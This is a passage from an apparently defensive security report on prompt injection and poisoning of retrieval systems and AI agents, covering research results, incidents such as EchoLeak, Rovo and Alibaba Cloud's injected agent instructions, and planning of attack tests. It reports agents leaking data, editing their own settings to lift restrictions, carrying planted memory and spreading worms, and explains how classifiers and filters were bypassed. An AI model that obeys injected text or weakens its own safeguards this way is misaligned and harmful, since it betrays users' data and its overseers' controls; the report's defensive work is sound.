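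A test that puts the attack straight into the context measures only f. In this example, the result would be 5 percent, although the attack affects only 0.1 percent of all questions. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier studies for skipping retrieval in this way, and they measured retrieval separately. They used 11 public collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents and planted one document for each of 100 questions per collection. Each planted document contained an instruction to answer "Yes" whatever the question.

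The ordinary version of this document never reached the top five results in any collection. After the researchers crafted it to match the expected question, it nearly always reached the top five in most collections, and usually did in the two hardest. Crafting one document cost as little as 21 cents. On a collection of financial questions, the attack also worked against all eight embedding models tested, including commercial ones.

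The attack's success depended on how closely the genuine documents matched the question, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. In MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, the fifth-best genuine passage had an average similarity of 0.75 where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. An organisation can therefore make an attack harder by having several good passages on the questions its staff ask most. Gaps in the collection deserve an assessor's attention for the same reason.

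Retrieval was near-certain only when the attacker anticipated the question and knew, or guessed well, which embedding model the system used. A document crafted for one model reached the top five only 10 percent of the time on another. The researchers tested only systems that rank by embeddings alone, not rerankers or hybrid search, which combines embeddings with keyword matching and which Mu and colleagues describe as the mainstream approach. Either might reduce the success rate, but confirming that would require testing against an attacker who adapts. For example, rewording the employee's question before searching lowered retrieval by less than 10 percentage points on most collections, and Chang and colleagues recovered the loss by crafting the document for several wordings at once.

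Their tests of email agents show how much the second condition can vary. For each of ten questions, they planted one malicious email in the mail of a real employee of Enron, a defunct energy company, and gave the agent tools. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the malicious email was among the top five retrieved every time. The model then sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts in 92 percent of runs, but ran the attacker's code in only 4 percent and gave the attacker's chosen answer in 2 percent. When several agents shared the work, the code ran in 72 percent. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the exact rates matter less than the spread, which suggests that a low rate for one kind of instruction does little to predict the rate for another.

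### Planted facts and planted instructions

A planted passage may contain no instruction. A wiki page that gives the wrong limit for travel expenses can mislead the assistant just by looking relevant. Like false evidence on the web, this is not strictly prompt injection. It usually affects only answers on that subject, while a planted instruction can affect unrelated matters, such as where the assistant sends private data.

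The best-known result on planted facts is from Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, who named the two requirements the retrieval condition and the generation condition. People often quote the study as showing that five documents among millions can control a system's answers 90 percent of the time. The experiment was narrower than that:

1. The researchers chose 100 questions from each of three public question sets. Each question had one factual answer, such as the name of a company's chief executive.
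2. They chose a wrong answer to each question and had GPT-4 write short texts in support of it.
3. They added five such texts per question to collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million. Misleading the system on all 100 questions therefore took 500 texts.
4. The system retrieved the five best matches and gave them to a language model. The main tests used Google's PaLM 2, which is long out of date.

The system gave the wrong answer to 97, 99 and 91 percent of the questions in the three sets, even though the attacker could not read the collection or query either model. But the attacker planted as many texts as the system retrieved. In the set with the 97 percent result, about 96 percent of the passages that reached the model were planted, so it had almost no genuine text to draw on. The attack succeeded less often when the system retrieved more than five passages, because the extra ones were genuine.

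Poisoning is also less effective with fewer planted texts, but it can still work. Zou and colleagues reached a 97 percent success rate with five texts per question on an older Llama model. When Chang and colleagues tried the method with one text per question on the same model and question set, it succeeded 58 percent of the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a 2025 follow-up, limited the attacker to one text per question and reported better results than existing attacks. Retrieving more passages is therefore a useful precaution but not a dependable defence.

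False facts are more easily retrieved than instructions because a false statement about a subject resembles a question about it. When Zou and colleagues planted false texts without tailoring them to the search, the system still retrieved 48, 99 and 36 percent of them in the three sets, whereas the untailored instruction in the retrieval-barrier study was never retrieved. Newer models may widen this gap, since those in the previous section's web-search experiment accepted false evidence far more often than they followed hidden instructions.

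Keeping out false facts depends mostly on controlling who can edit the collection and checking important claims against a source that the person who added them could not have changed. Filters that look for suspicious wording are unlikely to catch a false sentence that reads fluently.

### Two tests of defences

Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, built a benchmark called OpenRAG-Soc to test planted instructions on pages that resemble social media. It has 6,200 pages, about half with visible instructions and half with hidden ones, and each has a harmless counterpart for comparison. The researchers tried four open-weight models with three defences:

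- **Cleaning the page's code** removes hidden elements and risky attributes before the system stores the text.
- **Normalising characters** removes invisible ones and replaces some lookalikes with standard letters.
- **Requiring citations** makes the model support every sentence with a retrieved passage, and write the sentence again if it has no citation.

The table shows the percentage of questions on which the model followed the planted instruction.

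| Where the page held the instruction | No defence | Cleaning only | Normalising only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden elements | 34.0 | 12.3 | 33.1 | 5.0 |
| Text positioned off screen | 30.1 | 9.8 | 29.3 | 4.6 |
| Image descriptions | 27.8 | 11.1 | 27.0 | 4.8 |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 5.1 |
| Invisible characters | 23.2 | 23.0 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| Average | 24.9 | 13.1 | 21.3 | 4.7 |

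Cleaning had almost no effect on attacks that used invisible characters, and normalising had almost no effect on those that used hidden elements, so a product that offers only one of them leaves a gap. Neither had much effect on attacks that used screen-reader labels, where the improvement presumably came from the citation rule.

Cleaning added only 3.1 percent to the processing time, and cleaning and normalising together reduced the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points. The defences also worked fairly well on 2,350 real blogs, product documents and forum pages, where attacks that the researchers had adapted succeeded 28.9 percent of the time with no defence and 5.4 percent of the time with all three. Guo and Wei did not test an attacker who knows the system's full prompt.

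About half of the remaining failures came from instructions in the visible text of a page. Cleaning cannot remove these without also removing legitimate content, since manuals, for example, consist largely of instructions. Whether a sentence is suspicious can also depend on what the user asked. For example, "Delete all previous output" belongs in an answer about disk software but not in one about the news.

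That example comes from *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), in which Rai trained a small detector to read the question and the retrieved text together. With about half a billion parameters, the detector is small enough to run on an organisation's own computers. On 659 artificial test cases, it caught 99.4 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.6 percent of harmless cases. ProtectAI's public detector, which read only the retrieved text, caught 88.8 percent and wrongly flagged 7 percent. Meta's Prompt-Guard caught 90 percent but flagged 69 percent of the harmless cases, which would make it useless for most collections.

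Rai also wrote 120 pairs of cases in which the same sentence was harmless in one setting and an attack in the other. The new detector, which was designed to solve such cases, classified both cases correctly in 75 percent of the pairs, compared with 54 percent for ProtectAI's detector.

Suppose the employer in the illustration installed this detector and it performed as well as in the main test. It would stop 199 of the 200 planted passages, but it would also flag about 255 of the 9,800 harmless questions, so most alerts would be false. Assuming it would perform that well is generous, because the same pipeline generated both the training and test cases, and Rai did not test attackers who adapt to the detector.

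The detector caught only two of 300 false passages from PoisonedRAG (0.7 percent). The same model had caught 14.3 percent before its training. Rai treats false facts as outside the detector's scope, which is fair because the passages contain no instructions to detect. A claim that a product stops "RAG poisoning" may therefore not cover false facts, so buyers have reason to ask for separate results on them.

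### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their organisation's data. Ravia (2025) gives the discoverers' account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Copilot could search the employee's mailbox, Office files, internal sites and Teams chats. Outsiders could not use Copilot, but by emailing an employee they could put text in a mailbox that Copilot searched.

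The email did nothing until the employee asked Copilot a question and the search retrieved the email. Its instructions then made Copilot put sensitive information from the context into an image address, and the employee's software sent that information out when it tried to load the image, as in the Agentforce leak. EchoLeak was therefore a zero-click attack, meaning that the victim only had to use the system normally. Copilot also left the email out of its references, so the employee had no sign that the email was involved.

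The attack got past several protections. An injection classifier missed the email because its instructions could be read as a request to the human recipient, which is common in business email. A filter meant to remove outside links did not recognise every way of writing a link. A browser rule allowed images only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch content from other addresses.

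Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the researchers published it on 11 June. Aim Security's *EchoLeak* reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Microsoft rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 in GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, while the US National Vulnerability Database rates it at 7.5. Only Microsoft's score includes harm beyond the vulnerable component.

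*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls the attack the first known case of prompt injection leading to concrete data theft from a production system. "Theft" is too strong for a demonstration without victims, and researchers had already extracted data from other products. The discoverers claim, more narrowly and convincingly, that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious document or could extract only limited data. They showed that the malicious email surfaced for questions on various topics, but published no retrieval rate, so the risk to a typical mailbox is unknown.

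Microsoft (2025) describes a combination of detection, data governance, user consent and fixed rules that block known ways of sending data out. The fixed rules are the most dependable part, but they don't cover routes that nobody has found yet. In 2026, Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* recorded another flaw in the same product, which Microsoft had also already fixed, that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information.

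### Why permissions for people are not enough

Copilot gives each employee access only to data they may already see, as heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* points out. EchoLeak did not need to break that rule. Suppose an employee may read both a supplier's email and a confidential merger plan. When the employee asks a question, the software checks the employee's permission for each document, and both checks pass. The supplier has no right to read the plan, but the software does not check the supplier's permission because the supplier never requests anything.

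Such permissions work for people because people usually remember who wrote what. An employee who has read the merger plan does not send it to a supplier just because an email asks for "all relevant documents". The permission system has always implicitly relied on that judgement. When a model has both the plan and the email in its context, the email can influence what the model does with the plan. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", and it is another case of the confused deputy.

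A suitable check would consider who wrote each passage as well as who is reading it. Reddy and Gujral recommend access control based on provenance, meaning the recorded origin of a text. The application could keep outsiders' emails out of any context that contains private files, or it could allow the mixture but remove every link and image that might carry data out. Both rules depend on a record of who wrote each passage, which is lost when documents are split carelessly, and ordinary software has to enforce them. Merely labelling untrusted text for the model is a weaker defence, which a later section covers.

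Separating the sources makes the assistant less useful. An employee who wants to know whether the contract covers a customer's complaint needs the assistant to read both the customer's email and the company's file. For such work, blocking the routes by which data could leave is better, although it doesn't prevent misleading answers.

The discoverers give conflicting accounts of whether customers could have protected their data. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack, while Aim Security mentions an option to make Copilot ignore external emails. That option would have removed this entry point, but an organisation would need to confirm that it also covers outsiders' text in shared files and chats.

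Switching off an assistant's web search may not stop it from sending data to outside websites. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a 2026 demonstration involving Rovo, Atlassian's assistant, which searches an organisation's Jira tickets and Confluence documents. A user uploaded a file with hidden text and asked Rovo to organise some tickets. Rovo sent tickets and internal documents to an outside website without asking for approval. This happened even with web search switched off, because that setting left Rovo's tool for opening web addresses in place.

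Anyone who could get a user to upload a file could have written the hidden text, and PromptArmor names support tickets as another possible source. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, reported the problem on 23 May. It published its account more than two months later because Atlassian had only acknowledged the report and Rovo was still vulnerable. The account describes no theft by criminals. An administrator who switches off web access can test the change by asking the assistant to open a harmless page on the organisation's own server, then checking the server's log for the request.

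## Agents that use tools, run code and keep memory

Rovo could send tickets to an outside website because it had a tool for opening web addresses, which made it an agent as well as a search system. A simple RAG system fetches text once and then answers, whereas an agent reads more text after every action. Longer tasks therefore expose an agent to more text that could contain an injection, and an agent with more permissions can do more harm if an injection succeeds.

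### The agent loop

Suppose the clothes shop's programmer asks a coding agent to find out why the checkout page sometimes fails. The agent runs on the programmer's computer, where it can read and edit files and run commands. A typical task goes like this:

1. **Start.** The application builds the context from the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools, saved memory, any instruction files in the project, and the programmer's request.
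2. **Choice.** The model writes a tool call, such as a command to open the server's log.
3. **Action.** Ordinary software carries out the call, often with all the programmer's own permissions. It may ask for approval first.
4. **Result.** The software adds whatever comes back to the context.
5. **Repeat.** The model reads the context again and chooses another call, until it judges the task finished. It may then save notes for next time.

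Outsiders can influence the agent at the fourth step. If the log records the order notes from failed purchases, any customer can write text that the coding agent will read, even without access to the agent. The text usually stays in the context for the rest of the task, so it can affect how the agent uses tools it has not yet called. It can also direct the agent to more text by the same attacker.

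Let q be the share of tool results that contain an injection, and f the share of those injections that the model follows. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of n results misleads the agent is

1 − (1 − qf)ⁿ

Suppose, using invented figures, that one tool result in 1,000 contains an injection and the model follows 5 percent of them. The chance that an agent follows at least one injection during a task is then 0.05 percent with 10 results, 1 percent with 200 and almost 10 percent with 2,000. This calculation assumes that results are independent, but an agent working in one poisoned project may read the same injected text repeatedly. Still, a buyer can't judge the risk from a success rate per tool result without knowing how many results a typical task involves.

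Permissions affect how much damage a successful attack can do. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, that let another browser extension forge the user's click and start a task. The security company Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high by default, but critical if the user had let the agent act without asking. A forged click is not prompt injection, but with the same permission, an agent that followed an injected instruction would also act without asking.

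A list of commands that an agent may run without approval can permit more than it seems to. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes how Will Vandevanter of the security company Trail of Bits got agents to run unauthorised code through commands their developers considered safe. The agents checked each command's name but not its options, and some harmless-looking programs have options that start other programs.

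### Entry points that involve no browser

The shop's coding agent could meet an outsider's text in all of these places without ever operating a web page.

| Entry point | Who can write it | Why an assessor might overlook it |
|---|---|---|
| Repository files | Anyone whose changes the project has accepted, and the authors of any project the user downloads | Comments and documentation seem harmless because they do not run |
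| Issues and pull requests | Anyone with an account, if the project is public | An agent may start work on them before a person has read them |
| Logs | Anyone whose input the software records | The text comes from the organisation's own server |
| Package pages | Whoever published the package | The agent may find the package itself |
| Calendar invitations | Anyone who can send the user an invitation | The text appears in the user's own calendar |
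| Error messages | Whoever runs the service, and anyone whose input the message repeats | Developers think of errors as technical information |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever supplies the tool | They enter the context before the agent has done anything |

Agents are especially exposed to prompt injection through issues when they work in a build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes a project's code. In December 2025, Aikido Security reported that some projects were inserting issues, pull requests and code-change descriptions directly into the prompts of such agents. According to SmarterArticles, Aikido's Rein Daelman demonstrated the problem on the public repository for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. An issue caused the agent to reveal access keys for Google's services and the repository. Google fixed the problem within four days. A later section covers the compromise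 of the coding tool Cline, a real attack on such a pipeline.

Some attacks on agents need no instruction to the model. In a test by Becca Lynch of NVIDIA, which SmarterArticles also describes, a pull request added a malicious package to the list of software a project depends on. The coding agent Cursor, set to run commands automatically, installed the package as part of its normal work, and the installation ran the attacker's code. A filter that looks for instructions to a model would have found none in the list.

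### The Alibaba Cloud error messages

In early December 2026, a developer reported that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had returned instructions for AI agents. The tool lets people and agents manage the Chinese provider's cloud computing services by typing commands. The developer, who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX, had used an agent with the tool for about an hour without trouble. Then requests about computing, databases, billing and identity began to fail, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

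Some of the failed requests returned 7,153 bytes of English text in place of a normal answer. It told the agent to collect and send back:

- the computer's login name and the email address the developer used for code changes
- its public internet address and, if it was a cloud machine, the provider, region and machine
- the agent's name and model, which it was to look up in settings files and environment variables
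- the address of the project's code repository
- the agent's task, instructions, limits and tools.

The last item amounts to most of the system prompt. *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the text contained both a threat to refuse the request and an offer to unblock later ones. The agent was told to send the information to another address on Alibaba Cloud's domain.

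The developer sent nothing. There is no evidence that anyone else's agent complied, but Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any data.

The developer's checks point to Alibaba Cloud's servers, rather than a tampered copy of the tool, as the source of the text. The developer repeated the requests with a separate program that checked the server's certificate, the digital document that proves which domain a server belongs to. The certificate was valid, and the developer's computer had no extra certificate that would have let someone intercept the connection and change the reply. A different program received the same text when it identified itself exactly as the official tool did, but it received ordinary errors when the identifier was slightly different. These checks all come from one person's machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the result, but the company then confirmed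 that its own systems had sent such text.

On 2 December, Alibaba Cloud's customer service account on the social network Weibo described the text as a measure against abuse. It said a user's frequent calls through an agent had triggered a risk-control policy, which blocked the requests and returned a prompt asking about the environment in which the task was running. The company said this was meant to distinguish suspicious automation from ordinary use, and that it would use the information only for security. It promised to take such measures in future only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop returning them as prompts.

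The company blamed a high rate of requests, but that does not fully explain why the developer could trigger the text with a single request. Cornelißen reports that this worked even without an access key. The Hacker News suggests that the developer's connection may have been flagged after the earlier hour of heavy use. About 40 minutes before the failures began, James Kettle of the security company PortSwigger had published the same text, which Kettle's AI testing tool had received from a target in a private bug bounty programme (a scheme that pays researchers for finding flaws). Nobody has confirmed that the two incidents are linked. Alibaba Cloud has issued no security advisory and has not confirmed that the change is complete.

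A cloud provider has good reason to detect automated abuse, and other defenders also write text aimed at hostile agents. Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports tests in which deceptive prompts led attacking agents to decoys and dead ends and reduced their success by up to 91 percent. Those decoys waste an intruder's time on the defender's own systems, whereas Alibaba Cloud's text told a customer's agent to read files on the customer's computer and disclose what it found, without asking the customer. A provider that suspects abuse can slow or refuse the requests, or ask the account holder to explain them.

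This was an indirect prompt injection, whatever the company's motive, because a third party used a tool result to give instructions to someone else's agent. The valid certificate proved that the text came from Alibaba Cloud, but not that an agent could safely follow it. The same is true of a verified email sender or a signed software package. A customer may trust a provider to report the state of a database accurately without giving it any authority over the customer's agent.

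The certificate also shows why a list of approved domains can fail. A company that let its agent connect only to Alibaba Cloud would still have let the data out, because the return address was on the same domain. It would also have needed a rule about what the agent may read and send.

Gen Agent Trust Hub's *alibabacloud-cli-guidance* (2026), a March audit of a guidance package for agents that use Alibaba Cloud's command-line tool, identified Alibaba Cloud's responses as a possible route for indirect injection but rated the package "safe". The rating may be fair for the package itself, but a buyer who read only the rating would have missed the warning. Alibaba Cloud, which sells its own protection against prompt injection, tells customers that any application is exposed if it reads untrusted text and holds sensitive permissions.

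### Descriptions of tools

MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools, creates an entry point for prompt injection before the agent does any work. A program called an MCP server supplies the tools and sends the application a list of them. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs it needs, such as a recipient and a message. The application normally puts these descriptions into the context so that the model can choose a tool and use it correctly.

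A tool description written by an outside supplier is untrusted text, but it reads like part of a manual. The model reads all the descriptions in one context, so one tool's description can change how it uses another tool.

In April 2025, researchers at Invariant Labs demonstrated this with WhatsApp. In their test, the user had connected an agent to a legitimate MCP server for WhatsApp and to a second server that supposedly offered a random fact each day. The second server later changed its tool's description, and the new text caused the agent to use the legitimate WhatsApp tool to send the user's message history to the attacker's phone number. According to SmarterArticles, the user would have seen what looked like an ordinary outgoing message.

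The attacker supplied the second server. The researchers published their code as a demonstration, so it does not show that criminals used the method. Requiring approval for each use of the malicious tool would not have helped, because the agent never had to call it. The data left through the WhatsApp tool, which the user had already approved. The user could have refused only when connecting the second server, and its description was still harmless then.

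An application can make this harder by showing users the full tool descriptions and asking for approval again whenever one changes. The assessor should check that it does, and compare the descriptions in the application's log with those the user saw. This comparison can reveal a change, but someone still has to judge whether the new wording is harmful. It also can't detect an injection in the results from a server whose description is accurate.

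Approval can fail in other parts of the same system. NSFOCUS's *Prompt Injection* summarises two flaws from July 2025 in how Cursor trusted and verified MCP connections. An attacker could have used them to secretly run commands on a developer's computer and reach source code and cloud passwords. NSFOCUS found no figures for data lost.

### Coding agents that can change their own settings

A coding agent must be able to edit files. Some files control the agent itself or contain commands that the programming software runs automatically. If the agent can edit these files without approval, an injected instruction can make the agent remove its own restrictions.

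Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* describes a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that can also act as an agent. Copilot could change files in a project without the user's approval, including the project's settings file. Someone who could put text into the project's source files could exploit this to run code on the developer's computer. Microsoft published the flaw on 12 August 2025 with a severity of 7.8 out of 10. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) lists it as not exploited and notes that it required some action by the user.

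Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-32853* (2025) lists version 17.14.12 of Visual Studio 2022, Microsoft's programming software, as the first without the flaw. It also says that an attack might in some cases have spread by itself. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, the official record, classes the flaw as "command injection", an older category, so a security team that searches its records only for "prompt injection" could miss flaws like this one.

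Amazon's programming software, Kiro, had a similar weakness, which the security company Mindgard described in August 2026. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) reports that the attacker had to supply a project, and the user had to open it in a particular way and then send the agent a message. Any message would do, even one that had nothing to do with the attacker's text. The data then left in four stages:

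1. Text in the project influenced the agent.
2. The agent read sensitive information on the user's computer.
3. It wrote that information into one of Kiro's configuration files.
4. Another part of Kiro acted on the changed configuration and connected to an outside address.

The agent sent nothing out, so a control that monitored only its network requests would have missed the leak. For this reason, Mindgard attributes the leak to the whole sequence rather than any one stage. The attack worked in both trusted and untrusted Kiro projects. Mindgard demonstrated it on version 0.7.45 for Windows. Amazon fixed it on 15 January, more than seven months before the account appeared.

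In June 2026, Amazon fixed another Kiro vulnerability involving configuration files, CVE-2026-10591, rated 8.8. Hidden instructions on a web page could make Kiro rewrite its list of MCP servers and run an attacker's commands. The attacker did not need to supply a project, because Kiro only had to read the page.

The assessor should list every file that changes what the agent may do, or that other software runs automatically, and check whether the agent can edit it without a person's approval. If an injected prompt makes the agent write to such a file in one session, software will read the altered file in the next, so the attack can continue.

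### Memory in later sessions

Saved memory works in a similar way, but the stored text may be a single sentence among hundreds of ordinary notes. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets an agent to save text that will influence it later. The shop's support assistant had this problem with its shared file of notes.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, describes memory with two operations:

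Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

In the first, the system updates the old memory after session t with τₜ, the record of everything that happened in the session, to produce the new memory Mₜ. In the second, the system selects cₜ before session t begins, where cₜ is the part of the existing memory that seems relevant to the new task xₜ.

The attacker in *MemoryDojo* alters a tool result in one session, but cannot change the system prompt, the user's requests, the memory software or any later tool result. The memory software updates the memory from each session's record, which includes tool results, so the altered result can enter the memory. It can then influence what the agent does in the next session, and the record of that session updates the memory again. Deleting the original email or file does not remove the copies in the session records or the memory.

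Saving text can also hide who wrote it, because a sentence that arrived as a tool result becomes a note in the agent's own memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a June 2026 study of the agent programs OpenClaw and Hermes, found an extreme case in Hermes, which copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of each session. An outsider's sentence can then end up beside the developer's instructions.

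That study separately measured how often an attack got its text into memory and, when it did, how often the text came back in a later session. The second rate was above zero for every type of attack on both programs. Hermes did worse than OpenClaw on both measures. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) attributes the difference to how the two programs write and retrieve memory. An agent that saves freely and reloads automatically may do better on long tasks, but it is easier to poison.

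The average number of affected sessions can understate how serious an attack on an agent's memory is. Suppose, again using invented figures, that an attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting an instruction into memory, that the agent loads it in every later session, and that the model follows it 20 percent of the time. Over 500 sessions, the attack affects 10 on average, but about 100 go wrong if the agent saves the instruction and none do if it doesn't. A test that ends after one session would miss nearly all of the harm.

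Researchers have begun to fill the gap Chu found in benchmarks for attacks that span sessions. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents in July. Without a defence, the attacks corrupted them at rates of 55 to 67 percent. The same agents were 91 to 97 percent accurate when not under attack, so an ordinary quality test would not have revealed the weakness.

Agents that kept passages intact in memory were the most vulnerable. Summarising the passages into notes weakened the attacks somewhat, and splitting them into separate facts worked better still, because it diluted the malicious text. Text from tools and from other agents did more damage than text from the user. An agent that checks what its user asks it to remember, but freely saves what it learns from tools, therefore leaves the more dangerous text unchecked. The researchers designed these attacks for testing, so the rates do not estimate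 how often agents meet such text in ordinary use.

Even someone who can only ask an agent questions may be able to poison its memory. Chu cites MINJA, an attack of this kind that got text into memory 98.2 percent of the time. That figure doesn't measure whether the agent later retrieves the text and acts on it. This kind of attack matters most where many people share one memory, as the shop's customers do.

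Commercial assistants are vulnerable too. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) used outside content to make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini save an invented fact about the user. The assistant could then use that fact in a later conversation, when the content that planted it was no longer present. The same attack texts worked across these products and different ways of managing memory.

In these tests, defences that relied on instructions to the model worked inconsistently across models and against adaptive attacks. Probes that read a model's internal activations did much better. The best scored between 0.93 and 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of attacks from harmless text. Probes transferred from one model to another scored between 0.74 and 0.85. As in Ye and colleagues' study, the probes need access to the model's internals.

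An agent's user or administrator needs to be able to see each saved item, its source and when the agent saved it. To test this, an assessor can put a harmless fact in a file, have the agent read the file, and then delete the file. The assessor then starts a new session and asks a question to which the fact is relevant. If the agent uses the fact in its answer, the assessor looks for the saved item and traces it back to the file. A single negative result proves little, because the agent may save the fact in one run and not in another.

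### Spread between agents

Many organisations now divide a task among several agents. One might read customers' emails and pass a summary to another that can issue refunds. The second agent never sees the emails, but an instruction in one of them can survive in the summary, where it seems to come from the first agent. Chu warns that one compromised agent can affect a whole network if the others trust its messages. Developers should therefore treat a message from another agent as no more trustworthy than the least trusted text the sender has read.

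An injected instruction can also tell an agent to copy the instruction into its output. If the next agent reads that output and follows the instruction, it passes on another copy. Security researchers call a program that spreads this way between computers, without human help, a worm. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits an earlier experiment, Morris II, with showing that prompts could copy themselves through AI applications, and another, Prompt Infection, with showing that they could do so through messages passed directly between models.

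Whether a worm keeps spreading depends on how many other agents each affected agent sends the text to (c) and the probability that each recipient is affected (p). Each affected agent causes c × p new cases on average. With 20 contacts and a 4 percent success rate, that average is 0.8 and the worm usually dies out. At 10 percent it is 2, and the number of new cases doubles at each step until the worm runs out of agents to reach. Halving the number of agents that each one can contact is therefore as useful as halving the model's failure rate, and ordinary software can enforce the contact limit.

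*AgentWorm* (2026) tested a worm that both spread between agents and persisted across sessions. A message from one agent caused another to change its own configuration file. The software loaded that file into the system prompt at the start of every session, so the agent kept sending the text to others. Some routes passed on exact copies. Where a model had to rewrite the message, the wording varied, which would defeat a filter that searches for an exact phrase. But the rewritten copies also lost some of their meaning, which limited how far the worm could spread unaided.

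*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* describes a worm that spread between different agent programs already in use. It travelled through saved files and needed no action by a user. How well a file carried the worm depended on where the software placed the file's contents in the context. The study also found that permission to read can be more dangerous than permission to write. When an agent reads a poisoned file, the attacker's instructions enter its context. This reverses the common security assumption that reading is safer than writing because it leaves the file unchanged.

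**Memory poisoning has already been attempted outside tests.** The companies that Microsoft caught planting recommendations in assistants' memories are one example. According to SmarterArticles, the security company Check Point reported in July 2026 that attackers were also planting configuration files for agents to load and trust in later sessions. Check Point's detections of indirect injection of all kinds rose about fivefold between March and May, to nearly 1 percent of the prompts it observed. These detections may include harmless text and failed attempts, so the rise does not show how many attacks succeeded.

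The evidence for self-copying prompts still comes from experiments. The warning about GitHub Copilot described a possibility, and Microsoft recorded no exploitation of that flaw. But the conditions for spread exist in products now in use. Organisations can check for them before an outbreak by looking for any agent that reads messages from other agents, can write to a file or memory that loads in later sessions, and can send messages without a person's approval.

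## Testing a system and reading published attack rates

A list of entry points and effects shows what a successful attack could do, but estimating how often attacks succeed requires a test. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker reached their goal. The two ways of counting can give very different results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a coding test in which 0.56 percent of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or about a third.

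### Planning a test

Suppose the clothes shop wants to know how easily a product review could trick its support assistant into issuing a refund. The testers should decide six things before anyone writes an attack.

| What to fix | The shop's choice | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | A product review | Testers type their attacks into the chat window and learn nothing about reviews |
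| Attacker's knowledge | The attacker knows which tools the assistant has and sees its replies, but not its system prompt | The assistant looks strong only because the attacker knew too little |
| Goal | A refund that no customer requested | Testers count a strange reply as a success, or overlook a refund because the reply looked normal |
| Number of attempts | 50 different reviews, with five runs of each | Testers stop when they like the result |
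| Safeguards | One round with every filter and limit on, and one with them off | Nobody can tell whether the model or a filter stopped the attacks |
| Ordinary work | 100 routine questions, including genuine refund requests | An assistant that refuses everything gets a perfect score |

The test should run on a copy of the system, with invented customers and payment software that moves no money. Ordinary software should check the refund log to decide whether an attack succeeded. Testers need to record the exact model and its settings, because settings can change the success rate. In Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 4.8, the model before Opus 5, 31.5 percent of attempts succeeded when the model reasoned before answering and 17.8 percent when it did not.

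Assuming a well-informed attacker is the cautious choice. It also saves time, because testers can skip the investigation a real attacker would have to do first. But the resulting attack rate applies to that attacker, not to everyone who might post a review.

Testers can reuse known attacks for a quick check after each software update, because these are easy to run and repeat. But resisting them is weak evidence of safety, since developers may already have trained the model or adjusted a filter to stop those attacks. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of attacks can give "a false sense of security". A serious test therefore also needs an adaptive attacker, one that changes its attacks in response to the system's defenses.

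The shop should test how well the assistant does its ordinary work, both with and without attacks. An assistant under attack might not make the refund the attacker wanted, but might also fail to answer the customer's question about sizes. That failure would satisfy an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the shop. The testers should also count how many genuine requests the filters block.

### A public competition with 272,000 attempts

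*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a competition run by the security company Gray Swan. AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute helped design it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, agents that write code, and "computer use" agents, which operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard.

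An attempt worked like this:

1. The participant picked a scenario, such as an assistant sorting a user's email, and a model whose real name the organisers had hidden.
2. The participant saw the conversation so far and the harmful action to bring about. They wrote text for one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of an email.
3. The model continued the task. The participant could look at the response, revise the text and try again before submitting an attack for judging.
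4. In most scenarios, software checked whether the model had taken the harmful action, and another model judged whether the final reply hid this from the user. Seven scenarios used only the first check and two used only the second.

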